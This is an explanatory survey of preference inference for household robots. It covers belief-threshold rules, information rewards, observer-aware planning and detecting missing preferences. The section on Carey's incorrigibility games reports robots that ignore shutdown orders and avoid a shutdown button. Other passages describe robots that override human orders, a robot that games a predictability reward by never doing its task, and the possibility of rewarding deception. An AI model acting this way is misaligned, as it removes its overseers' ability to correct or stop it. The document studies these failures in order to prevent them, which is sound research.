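The problem can arise in a setting as ordinary as the jigsaw household. Suppose the person does not care about the jigsaw and walks through the hall because the carpet is wet. Θ contains only "minds the jigsaw" and "does not mind". Her first detour raises the robot's belief that she minds from 0.2 to 0.58, and the second raises it to 0.88. The robot stays off the carpet, so nobody notices anything wrong. When she puts the finished jigsaw away while the carpet is still wet, the robot drives across the carpet.

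## Expressing preferences about beliefs and visible behaviour

A hypothesis space can contain only preferences that can be written as reward functions, and in an ordinary POMDP those are functions of states and actions. The person in the jigsaw household may have preferences that do not fit this form. She may care how sure the robot is before it drives onto the carpet, or whether she can tell from her chair which way it is about to go.

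### Why a state reward does not fix a level of certainty

One such wish is the rule that the robot must be at least 95% sure the carpet is clear before it crosses. No state reward can express it, because the expected reward for crossing is a straight line in p, the robot's probability that a jigsaw is there, and the rule switches at p = 0.05. An engineer might settle for a state reward that merely leads to the right behaviour. Let crossing a clear carpet be worth 10, crossing a jigsaw −50, and the hall 7. The robot then crosses when

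10(1 − p) − 50p > 7,

which means when p is below 0.05.

This matches her rule only because the hall is worth 7. If the alternative to crossing is worth v, the robot crosses when p < (10 − v)/60. When a chair blocks the hall and the only alternative is to abandon the delivery, worth −20, the robot will cross even with a 49% chance of hitting the jigsaw. If the hall is worth 9.4, the robot will refuse to cross at p = 0.02, which she would have allowed. A state reward sets an exchange rate between the jigsaw and everything else, so the certainty required for crossing varies with the alternatives, whereas her rule keeps it fixed.

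### Rules with thresholds on the belief

In *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, Bramblett and Srivastava let a user state such rules directly. They begin with a goal-oriented POMDP, in which the engineer specifies a set of goal states and a horizon H, the maximum number of steps. Each step before the goal has a cost of 1, so nobody has to tune a reward, and a run that never reaches the goal has a total cost of H.

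A belief-state query tests whether a statement about the state has a high enough probability under the current belief, for example Pr(carpet clear) ≥ c. The user combines queries into an ordered list of rules, each leading to one action:

1. If Pr(carpet clear) ≥ c, cross the carpet.
2. Otherwise, if Pr(jigsaw there) ≥ c, go through the hall.
3. Otherwise, look again.

The final catch-all rule ensures that every belief leads to exactly one action. The person decides the conditions and their order. The threshold c can be a parameter that the planner sets to minimise the expected number of steps, so she can write "nearly certain" without choosing a number. Different rules may have different thresholds, though one is enough here.

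### Why only finitely many thresholds matter

There are infinitely many values of c between 0 and 1, but most of them produce identical robots. Suppose the robot starts at Pr(carpet clear) = 0.5 and has a camera that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Its belief then depends only on d, the number of "clear" reports minus the number of "jigsaw" reports:

Pr(carpet clear) = 0.8^d / (0.8^d + 0.2^d)

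For d = 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and 0.996. The belief cannot take a value between 0.941 and 0.985, so a robot with c = 0.95 behaves exactly like one with c = 0.98, and both wait until one kind of report leads by three.

Suppose a look takes 1 step, crossing the carpet takes 5 and going through the hall takes 8, and driving over the jigsaw ends the run in failure, with a penalty of H = 100.

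| Threshold c | Lead needed | Average looks | Chance of a jigsaw when it crosses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 52.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 16.9 |
| 0.8 to 0.941 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% | 12.1 |
| 0.941 to 0.985 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 12.0 |
| 0.985 to 0.996 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.4% | 13.3 |

The expected cost is constant within each row and jumps between rows. The table continues beyond 0.996, but it has finitely many rows because a run of 100 steps can include only a limited number of looks.

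Bramblett and Srivastava prove this in general with a tree that branches on which rule applies and then on what the robot observes. With a finite horizon and finitely many observations, the tree has finitely many leaves, each representing one complete run. The belief at every point in the tree is a fixed number, so each condition along a run is an inequality between that number and a threshold. The inequalities determine the threshold values for which the run can happen. Two choices of thresholds that allow the same set of runs produce the same behaviour and therefore the same expected cost. Since there are finitely many sets of runs, there are finitely many costs to compare.

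The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the horizon. In the table, the costs fall towards a single best region, but this doesn't always happen. In one of Bramblett and Srivastava's examples, a robot that has lost contact with its spaceship must decide whether to repair itself or the ship. The expected cost has two separate local minima, so a search that only moves to lower costs can stop at the wrong one.

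### Searching the thresholds

Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, avoids listing all the cases in advance:

1. Start with a single region that contains every allowed setting of the thresholds.
2. Pick a region, usually one with a low estimated cost but sometimes another, to explore.
3. Draw a random setting from it and simulate one run.
4. Work out which settings in the region could have produced that run, and split the region into those that could and those that could not.
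5. Add the run's cost to the estimate for the part that could have produced it. The other part keeps its old estimate.
6. Repeat until time runs out, then return the region with the lowest estimate.

The probability that this returns the best region approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but there is no guarantee for any particular time limit.

Bramblett and Srivastava tested the search on four simulated problems. A car has to change lanes near another car that it cannot locate exactly. A rover collects rock samples, some of which would break it. The spaceship robot has 12 steps to reach the right repair station. A robot unsure of its position in a city has to visit a bank and then a shop. The last four columns below compare the results of one version of the search, averaged over ten trials, with those of thresholds drawn at random.

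| Problem | Search time | Cost, searched | Cost, random | Goal reached, searched | Goal reached, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 2 min | 4.39 | 22.10 | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Rock samples | 2 min | 18.19 | 60.91 | 96.0% | 41.3% |
| Spaceship | 30 s | 8.52 | 9.97 | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| Bank and shop | 5 min | 19.81 | 56.64 | 95.6% | 49.8% |

Two general-purpose optimisers given the same time got results close to those of the search. Bramblett and Srivastava describe their search as always finding the lowest-cost policy, but on the bank-and-shop problem one of the optimisers, particle swarm, averaged 18.95. The difference between its average and the search's is smaller than the variation between trials.

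They also ran DESPOT, a POMDP planner that did not have to follow the rules. Its cost was 20.0% lower on the spaceship problem and 13.3% lower on the bank-and-shop problem, but its behaviour fitted the user's rules, under any choice of thresholds, in only 7.3% of spaceship runs and no bank-and-shop runs. On the rock problem it reached the goal only 0.5% of the time, so there the rules also helped by guiding the planner's search.

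Following the rules "under any choice of thresholds" is a weak guarantee. In the jigsaw example, suppose the goal is only that the box reaches the study, and running over the jigsaw does not count as failure. The quickest plan is then to set c to 0.5 or less and cross at once. The robot obeys the rule as written, but "nearly certain" now means 50%. Bramblett and Srivastava give a similar case, in which a rover whose goal does not require rocks would set its thresholds so that no rock was worth collecting.

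Counting the damage as failure helps, but the planner's choice of c then depends on the horizon. With H = 50 instead of 100, the planner would choose the row with a lead of two, which leaves a 5.9% chance of a jigsaw and breaks the person's 95% rule. If she has a specific number in mind, the engineer should limit the search to thresholds at or above it, here 0.95.

### Paying the robot for certainty

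An alternative to writing rules is to reward the robot for being certain. A ρ-POMDP can do this with a reward such as the negative entropy,

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s),

which is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the robot is certain. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the optimal value is convex too, and standard solvers then need only small changes. Convexity also ensures that free information never hurts. A look replaces the current belief with several possible beliefs that average out to it, and under a convex reward the average reward of those beliefs is at least the reward of the current one.

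A penalty that starts when p exceeds 0.05 is not convex, so it can make a robot better off not looking. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) presents an online planner that accepts any reward on beliefs, but the convergence proof requires a continuous reward, so it does not cover a 95% rule, which has a jump.

A POMDP with information rewards produces a similar incentive using only ordinary rewards on states and actions. As Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, explain, the robot picks an extra action at each step alongside its usual one. It can commit to a value for some hidden fact, such as "clear", or commit to nothing. A correct commitment earns r_correct and a wrong one loses r_incorrect. If the designer wants commitment only above a certainty β, the two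 must satisfy

r_correct = ((1 − β)/β) × r_incorrect.

For β = 0.95, the penalty for a wrong commitment must be 19 times the reward for a correct one. Renoux and colleagues report that later work proved this model equivalent to the ρ-POMDP.

Garcia, Lima and Veiga used information rewards on a real robot that coached people through rehabilitation exercises in a test apartment (*Decision-Theoretic Planning Under Uncertainty for Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction*). They set β to 0.75 for whether the patient was tired. The robot's belief that the patient was tired rose over time, and when the robot became too unsure it asked, despite a penalty of 0.2 for each question. Each of the four sessions had a different participant, so the trial shows that the method runs on a robot but not how well it suits patients.

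Unlike a belief-state rule, an information reward is something the robot can forgo. Suppose crossing is worth 10 if the carpet is clear and −10 if not, and taking the hall is worth 7. If the probability p that the carpet isn't clear is 0.1, crossing at once has an expected reward of 8. Suppose also that a perfect look reduces the reward by 4, and the information reward is 1 for a correct commitment afterwards. Looking first then gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 − 4 + 1 = 6.7, so the robot crosses at once, even though the risk is twice what the person accepts. A larger information reward would fix this case, but it could also send the robot to inspect the carpet when it has no reason to cross. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes the usual choice of belief reward as "heuristic and environment-specific" and derives a weight for information gain instead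 of tuning one.

Renoux and colleagues extend the model to cover what a person knows. Their simulated robot patrols a corridor and tells an operator when an alarm turns red. It keeps an estimate of the operator's belief and earns a reward for committing to a value that it and the operator share. The designer wants the robot to be more than β sure of both the alarm and the operator's knowledge, but the formula requires only that the product of the two probabilities exceed β². With β = 0.8, a robot that is certain about the alarm and 70% sure that the operator knows would commit, since 0.7 is more than 0.64.

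### Planning for someone who is watching

Movement also conveys information. A robot bound for the hall and one bound for the carpet may start off in the same direction, and the person cannot relax until she sees which way it turns. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein) introduced the observer-aware MDP, in which the robot's reward depends on what an observer is likely to believe about its goal or abilities. In this model, the observer sees every state and action.

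Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, allow her to see only part of what happens, for instance through a doorway. Their model adds four main ingredients to an MDP:

- A target variable ψ, which is whatever the observer is trying to work out. It may be the robot's goal, its next action or its next state, and it can change at each step.
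- An observation function, which gives the probability of what she sees after each move.
- A model of her reasoning. She assumes that the robot pursues some reward of its own and is Boltzmann-rational, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
- A reward for the robot that depends on her belief β about ψ, as well as on states and actions.

Here β is a distribution, not a certainty threshold or a rationality parameter. The robot sees the full state and everything she sees, so it can work out her belief if the model of her is right.

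Lepers and colleagues define three properties of behaviour by choosing ψ and the reward.

**Legibility** means that the observer can tell the robot's goal from its actions. The reward is higher the closer her belief is to certainty about the true goal. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for the hall or the carpet. It is heading for the hall, and at the start it can keep to the right or stay in the middle. She expects a hall-bound robot to keep right with probability 0.6 and a carpet-bound one with probability 0.1. Keeping right raises her belief in the hall to 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, while staying in the middle lowers it to 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.31. The robot may therefore accept a slightly longer path to keep right.

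**Explicability** means that the robot's behaviour fits what an observer expects of a robot with some sensible goal. The model adds the possibility, ψ₀, that the robot is moving at random, and the reward is −β(ψ₀), where β(ψ₀) is the probability the observer assigns to ψ₀. An explicable robot need not reveal its goal.

**Predictability** means that an observer can guess what comes next. At each step she guesses the next action or state she thinks most likely, and the reward is minus the probability that her guess is wrong.

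Making a robot's goal legible can conflict with making its movement look purposeful. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, a legible robot takes a detour away from both goals to show which one it is heading for, and the detour makes it look more like a robot moving at random. Rewarding both properties shortens the detour.

### How the observer-aware solver behaved

Lepers and colleagues tested their planner in simulated mazes with some cells hidden from the observer. The table compares it with a robot that takes the fastest route. Values closer to zero are better, and the travel penalties count only movement.

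| Property | Observer-aware value | Fastest-route value | Observer-aware travel | Fastest-route travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Predictable states | −2.46 | −8.40 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

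The legible robot went to a visible cell and stepped in and out of sight several times before heading for its goal, because each reappearance strengthened the observer's belief. When the observer noticed the robot in visible cells only half the time, it chose a longer path with more visible cells.

Some rewards led to robots that never finished the task. One robot, rewarded only for predictable actions, stayed in a corner and chose "down" forever. The observer predicted "down" correctly each time while believing that the robot was somewhere else. A small penalty for each move fixed this. Engineers should include such a penalty, since the easiest way to collect a reward for what somebody believes may be to avoid doing the task.

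Lepers and colleagues used a version of heuristic search value iteration, which narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. Solvers for ordinary POMDPs generalise from one belief to nearby ones because the optimal value is convex. Here it may be neither convex nor continuous, so they stored a separate value for each pair of state and observer belief. They stopped each run when the bounds were within 0.001 of each other or after an hour. The predictability problems converged much faster than the others, probably in part because their maze had fewer open spaces. Starting from bounds based on the movement penalties generally gave better early results than starting from the loosest possible bounds. Deciding whether a plan can reach a given value is PSPACE-complete for finite horizons, so an efficient exact method for large problems is unlikely. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein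 (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, reduce the work in the fully observed version by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a grid.

These experiments involved no human observers. Miura and Zilberstein cite evidence that people's judgements of an agent's goal correlate well with Bayesian inference, but a particular person may interpret a swerve differently. An engineer could also use the same mathematics to make an agent deceptive, by rewarding it for giving observers a false belief.

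### Who writes the preference down

All of these methods require somebody to recognise the concern and formalise it.

| Method | Whose belief matters | What somebody must write | What the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state queries | The robot's | Rules, their order, and the goal | Thresholds |
| Information rewards | The robot's, or its estimate of a person's | Which facts matter, the certainty wanted, and the size of the reward | Actions, including when to commit |
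| Observer-aware planning | The observer's, as modelled | What she sees, how she reasons, and which property to reward | Actions |

Bramblett and Srivastava argue that their rules are accessible to non-experts, but they leave tools for helping people write the rules to future work. Their formal rule list for the bank-and-shop problem has about a dozen conditions, not counting repeats for each building. They also cite a method by Mazzi and colleagues that learns conditions on the belief from records of past behaviour. With this method, people don't have to write the rules by hand, but they need records that show the preference.

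If nobody writes the preference down, the planner still acts on some level of certainty. With crossing worth 10 or −10 and the hall worth 7, the robot crosses whenever p is below 0.15, three times the risk the person accepts. That threshold follows from rewards that somebody set for other reasons. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, treat such unstated requirements as a central difficulty in getting robots to do what users want. The person may not think to state a rule about certainty if she assumes the robot can see the carpet as well as she can.

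A belief-state query can refer only to things the model represents. If the robot's map shows the jigsaw as flat floor, Pr(carpet clear) has no meaning in the model, and someone has to add a state variable before the person's rule can be written.

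## Detecting that no listed preference fits

Suppose the engineer of the household robot has listed two things the person might want, speed and quiet. If she wants speed, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 7. If she wants quiet, the short route is worth 9, because it passes the chair where she reads, and the long route is still worth 7. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each preference and assumes β = 0.5. She actually cares about the jigsaw on the sitting-room carpet, which is not on the list.

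She then walks to the study through the hall three times. The Boltzmann model gives these detours the following probabilities:

| Explanation | One detour | Three detours | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants speed | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Wants quiet | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.76 |
| Chooses at random (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.125 | not considered |
| Minds the jigsaw | 0.9998 | 0.999 | not considered |

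The robot's belief that she wants quiet has risen to 0.76, but the short route is still worth about 9.2 on average and the long route 7, so the robot drives over the jigsaw. Further detours do not help. After ten, the belief is 0.98, and the short route is still better under both preferences.

The three detours would be about six times as probable if she were choosing by coin flip as they are if she "wants quiet". Bayes' rule doesn't use this fact, because it only compares the listed preferences with each other. To rescale its beliefs, the robot divides by the average probability that the list gave to her behaviour, about 0.013, so the updated beliefs don't show how low that probability was.

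### Orders that make no sense to the robot

Suppose she now orders the robot to take the long route. The robot will refuse however often she repeats the order, because the long route is best under neither "wants speed" nor "wants quiet". Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its estimate of θ only carries out orders that are best under at least one θ it considers.

The same thing happens less visibly when θ is a list of weights and some features are missing from it. Milli and colleagues simulate a person who orders a robot to take one of ten actions at each step. Each action has ten features, and both the feature values and the person's weights on them are random. Her orders contain mistakes at a rate that corresponds to β = 0.5 here. The robot finds the weights that make her past orders most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and takes the best action under those weights.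 If this robot could see only one of the ten features, the best action in its model would always be the one with the highest or lowest value of that feature, so it would override any order to take one of the other eight.

The simulations compare the robot's reward with what it would have received by always obeying. A robot whose model has the right features gets more reward than it would by obeying. A robot whose model is missing features disobeys too often and can get less, in which case the person would be better off with one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient than it should be, but it still eventually gets more reward than it would by always obeying.

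In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, both missing and extra features leave the person worse off after ten steps. After a hundred, the robot with extra features has learned to ignore them and they no longer leave the person worse off, but the robot with missing features still overrides good orders. These results assume that the extra features are random noise and, like Milli and colleagues' model, that steps are independent and rewards are weighted sums.

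Milli and colleagues also turn the refusals into a test. Apart from orders that are best under no weights at all, a maximum-likelihood robot always obeys the first order it receives, provided the designer puts a generous cap on the size of the weights. If the robot would often refuse single orders, its features are probably wrong. The test works as follows:

1. Obey the first B orders, whatever they are.
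2. For each of these orders, estimate θ from that order alone and check whether the robot would have chosen the same action.
3. If the share of matches is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, go on obeying permanently. Otherwise start acting on the estimate of θ from all the orders.

With B = 10, a robot with missing features did better with the test than without it, and a robot with the right features did no worse. In the jigsaw household, a single order to take the long route would count as a mismatch. But the test uses only the first B orders. If the person starts her jigsaw in the robot's second month, the robot will have passed the test long before then.

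### Ignoring a shutdown order

Obeying when in doubt works only if the robot has a reason to obey. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs small games in which a robot with a faulty model ignores even an order to shut down.

In these games θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. Action a eventually gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, and action a′ gives a reward of 1, so a is slightly better if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. The robot infers θ from the person's orders. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the reward for a as 2 + 52θ. Both possible values, 2 and 54, are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes a whatever it believes about θ.

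A faulty robot encounters θ = 1 in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding a shutdown button on the way to the payoff doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

Carey's worked examples use the sign error, and he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble "with trivial modification". For instance, a robot with the correct payoffs whose prior rules out θ = 1 expects a payoff of 2 from a. It takes a whatever the person says, because no order can raise a probability of zero. This robot has the same defect as one whose list is missing a concern.

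If the engineer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can again do well by ordering a′ first, then ordering a shutdown if the robot takes a instead. She gets 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The protection fails if the robot can reach its goal without passing the button, because the faulty robot will take that route.

Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward also makes robots that work correctly shut down, so nobody benefits. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing works if avoiding the button has some downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

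Carey built these games to show that such failures are possible, and they don't measure how common the failures are. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a robot never does worse than it would by obeying blindly, but their theorem requires correct beliefs about θ, which the faulty robots don't have. Carey concludes that engineers should look for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small verified module rather than on an entire prior and reward function being right.

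### How much an incomplete objective can cost

A robot that takes no orders can do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world described by several attributes, all of which matter to the person. The robot's objective mentions only some of them. Their result, which also appears in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, rests on these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
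- A continuous limit on resources also rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- The robot's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and never changes.
- The robot eventually pushes this objective as high as it can go.

If the robot settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute that its objective leaves out ends up at its minimum.

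Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this hurts the person without limit if and only if one further condition holds. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give her at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually brings her utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

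The proof of sufficiency starts with the set of states that give the person utility of at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can raise its score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and putting the resources into one that its objective includes. The robot's highest-scoring state overall therefore lies outside the set, where the person's utility is less than u.

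A small example shows the difference the condition makes. Let x be how fast the robot works and y how undisturbed the house is, and let the person's utility be x + y. Suppose the feasible states are those with e^x + e^y ≤ 2. Her utility is highest at x = y = 0, where it is 0. The robot maximises x alone, so it lowers y as far as it can, even though x can never rise above about 0.69. Her utility ends at about −4.3 if y can fall to −5, and at about −99.3 if y can fall to −100.

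If the limit is instead x + y ≤ 0, the states with a utility of 0 form an endless line, so the condition fails. The robot can then raise x forever while her utility stays at 0. The unlimited loss comes from diminishing returns, where the robot gives up ever more y for ever smaller gains in x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The system optimises only the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and drops below where it started, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the final total is about 14.1, compared with 20 for the best balance, so the loss is limited. An unlimited loss requires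 an attribute that can keep getting worse.

Because of the early rise, anyone judging such a system by a short trial would have seen an improvement. Hadfield-Menell suggests that optimisation tends to work out well in the short term partly because people choose objectives that match their wishes in circumstances close to the present ones.

### Treating β as unknown

The robot in the three-detour example could have noticed that something was wrong by estimating how well its list explains the person. Bobu and colleagues do this by treating β as a second unknown alongside θ. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

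b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) π_H(a_H | s, θ, β)

If one of the listed preferences is right, the person's choices look nearly optimal under it, and the belief moves towards a high β. If none is right, her choices look random under all of them, and the belief moves towards a low β. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence.

Suppose the robot considers β = 0, 0.5 and 2, and starts with equal probabilities for all six combinations. After the three detours its beliefs are:

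| β | Wants speed | Wants quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The robot is now 91% sure that the model with β = 0 describes her best. Its belief that she wants quiet has risen only from 0.50 to 0.52, whereas it rose to 0.76 with the fixed β. If she had walked straight across the carpet three times instead, β = 2 would have had the highest probability, at 0.62.

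Bobu and colleagues propose raising a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ on the list. With ε = 0.1, the three detours trigger the flag. They suggest, for example, that a robot working jointly with someone can stop and ask for clarification, while a robot carrying out a task on its own can discard the input and continue.

In the jigsaw household, discarding the input would be a mistake. If the robot ignores the detours, it goes back to its prior, under which the short route is best. This stops it from learning something false but doesn't protect the jigsaw. When the robot flags input that fits badly, it has to ask a question or plan more carefully.

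Comparing values of β across preferences also requires care, because β depends on the scale of the rewards. When a preference's rewards differ little between routes, it predicts choices as noisy as a careless person's. "Wants quiet" beat "wants speed" in the first table only because its rewards for the routes differ by 2 instead of 3, so it gives a detour a higher probability. Bobu and colleagues therefore give every θ the same length, which makes the values of β comparable.

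An experiment tested this idea with twelve people who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a distance that was not among the features, the robot's belief spread across all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

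### Learning less from a push that fits badly

A full joint belief is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing its arm. For this case, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the push itself:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u_H is the person's push, k is its number of dimensions, λ is the weight she puts on saving effort, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The robot's list might include the cup's height above the table. If she presses the cup straight down, her push is close to u* and β̂ is large. If she twists the cup upright, she may also lower it a little by accident, but a much gentler push would have lowered it that much, so β̂ is small.

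The robot then adjusts its weights:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α w (Φ_D − Φ_R)

Φ_R is the features of the path the robot had planned, Φ_D is the features of the path the person's push suggests, and α is the step size. The minus sign is there because the weights are costs. The factor w is the estimated probability that the listed features explain the push. At w = 1 this is the usual learning rule. At w = 0.1 the robot learns a tenth as much from the push, and at w = 0 it learns nothing.

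To calculate w, the robot needs typical values of β̂ for explained and unexplained pushes. Bobu and colleagues collected these from twelve more people, whom they had told which feature to correct. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature was on the robot's list (p = 0.0017). An engineer using the method needs similar recordings, and Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration.

Another twelve people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's list included the relevant feature in one task but not the other. Each participant worked with both the new rule and the usual one, without knowing which was which.

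| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | No difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) |
| Wandering of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with the new rule (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task correctly and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the two methods. This is what one would expect from a rule that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the right one. The trial conditions were also favorable, because the researchers showed participants the exact path to teach, and ten of the twelve had a technical background.

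### Features that demonstrations leave open

A robot can have the right feature on its list and still not learn from demonstrations how much a person cares about it. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee three times, concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at 20, 45 and 70 cm. Either she doesn't care about the laptop, or she cares but was too busy with the cup to show it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the person demonstrates that feature, so she can be careful about the cup and careless about the laptop in the same movement. When a feature's β is near zero, the demonstrations carry almost no information about its weight.

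Their method looks for features that vary more than they should:

1. Calculate the variance of each feature across the demonstrations.
2. Compare it with the variance in simulated demonstrations, some by people who attend to the feature and some by people who ignore it. Without this comparison, a spread of 25 cm means little.
3. Treat every subset of the features as a possible set of neglected ones, and find the most probable subset. Four features give 16 subsets and eight give 256.
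4. Tell the person which features the robot is unsure about, and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
5. Learn the weights from both sets of demonstrations, trusting each set mainly on the features the person attended to in it.

In simulation, the robot started from ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and received up to five more. It generally recovered the right reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones. The exception came when the simulated person neglected the cup's height above the table. The robot then did well from the start, because paths that served the other features also happened to keep the cup low.

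Merker and colleagues then had twelve people teach a real arm. In one condition the robot named the neglected feature before asking for demonstrations, in another it first showed what it had learned so far, and in the third it just asked. Normalised reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. Much of this gain came from the weighting in step 5. Without the weighting, reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature, and when all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers argue that only naming the feature justifies the weighting, since otherwise the robot has no way to tell what the person was attending to. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the request but not the detection.

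All of this works only for features that somebody has already listed. To keep the number of subsets manageable, Merker and colleagues have a language model remove features that don't matter for the task, and they prompt it to reject any feature whose effect is unclear. That spares people pointless questions about forks and apples, but an engineer worried about unmodelled concerns would want the model to keep unclear features, at least for things that somebody could break.

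### A wrong preference can fit

A poor fit suggests that the list of preferences is incomplete, but a good fit does not prove that it is complete. Bobu and colleagues again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, this time from a different starting position. Some of the paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people took a direct route past the laptop, and for one of these paths the robot correctly reported low confidence. Given all twelve demonstrations together, the robot favoured the laptop explanation, though less confidently than when the laptop really was the concern.

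The same can happen in the jigsaw household. Suppose the engineer adds a third preference, "dislikes wheel marks on the carpet", which makes the short route worth 5 and the long route 7. With equal priors, three detours raise the belief in this preference to 0.84, and its most probable β is 2. The robot raises no flag and takes the hall, so nobody has reason to complain until the person moves her jigsaw to the hall floor.

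This complicates the advice Milli and colleagues draw from their simulations to err on the side of too many features. Their extra features are random numbers unrelated to anything the person cares about, so a robot soon learns to disregard them. In a real house, features overlap, so a longer list is more likely to include one that can be mistaken for the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues expect a robot with a richer list to need many more inputs, and more varied ones, before it can tell that no single feature explains them all. For the jigsaw, a useful input would be a walk on a day when the wheel marks and the jigsaw call for different routes.

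### A bad fit has more than one cause

Low confidence can also mean that the list is right and the model of the person is wrong. Suppose she does want speed, but goes through the hall each morning because the post is there. The robot sees the same three detours and calculates the same low β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases.

Their own study includes a false alarm of this kind. The robot measured how close the cup stayed to the table by adding up its distance from the table along the whole path. The best path by this measure drops the cup to the tabletop at once and slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and one such demonstration left the robot uncertain about what they wanted. It needed all twelve demonstrations to learn the right weights. Everyone was teaching a feature on the list, but the robot's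 model of a good demonstration was wrong.

A low β can also describe either someone who is erratic or someone who is consistent about an unlisted concern. A person who chose by flipping a coin would take the hall ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. A long run of identical choices that no listed preference favours therefore suggests a consistent reason, which may be a concern or just the post.

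The two causes call for different repairs. If the reason is the post, the robot needs a better model of her errands and should keep using the short route, because going through the hall would make her worse off by 3 per delivery with no benefit. If the reason is the jigsaw, the robot needs a new entry in its model, and each crossing makes her worse off by 17. The robot can calculate the loss of 3 but not the loss of 17, because its model has no entry for the jigsaw.

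## Adding missing states, actions and goals during operation

A robot that notices its model fits badly still needs something to add to it. In the jigsaw household, it needs a variable for the jigsaw, a reward for driving over it and a probability that the person minds. Several kinds of model allow such additions while the robot operates. They differ in what can be added and in whether the robot, a person or a language model supplies it.

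### Searching for an unknown action

An MDP with unawareness, or MDPU, describes an agent that knows it may be missing some actions, like a first-time video-game player who hasn't discovered all the moves. Halpern and colleagues start with an ordinary MDP and add:

- S₀, the states the agent knows about at the start.
- g_A(s), the actions available in state s, and g₀(s), the ones among them that the agent knows about at the start.
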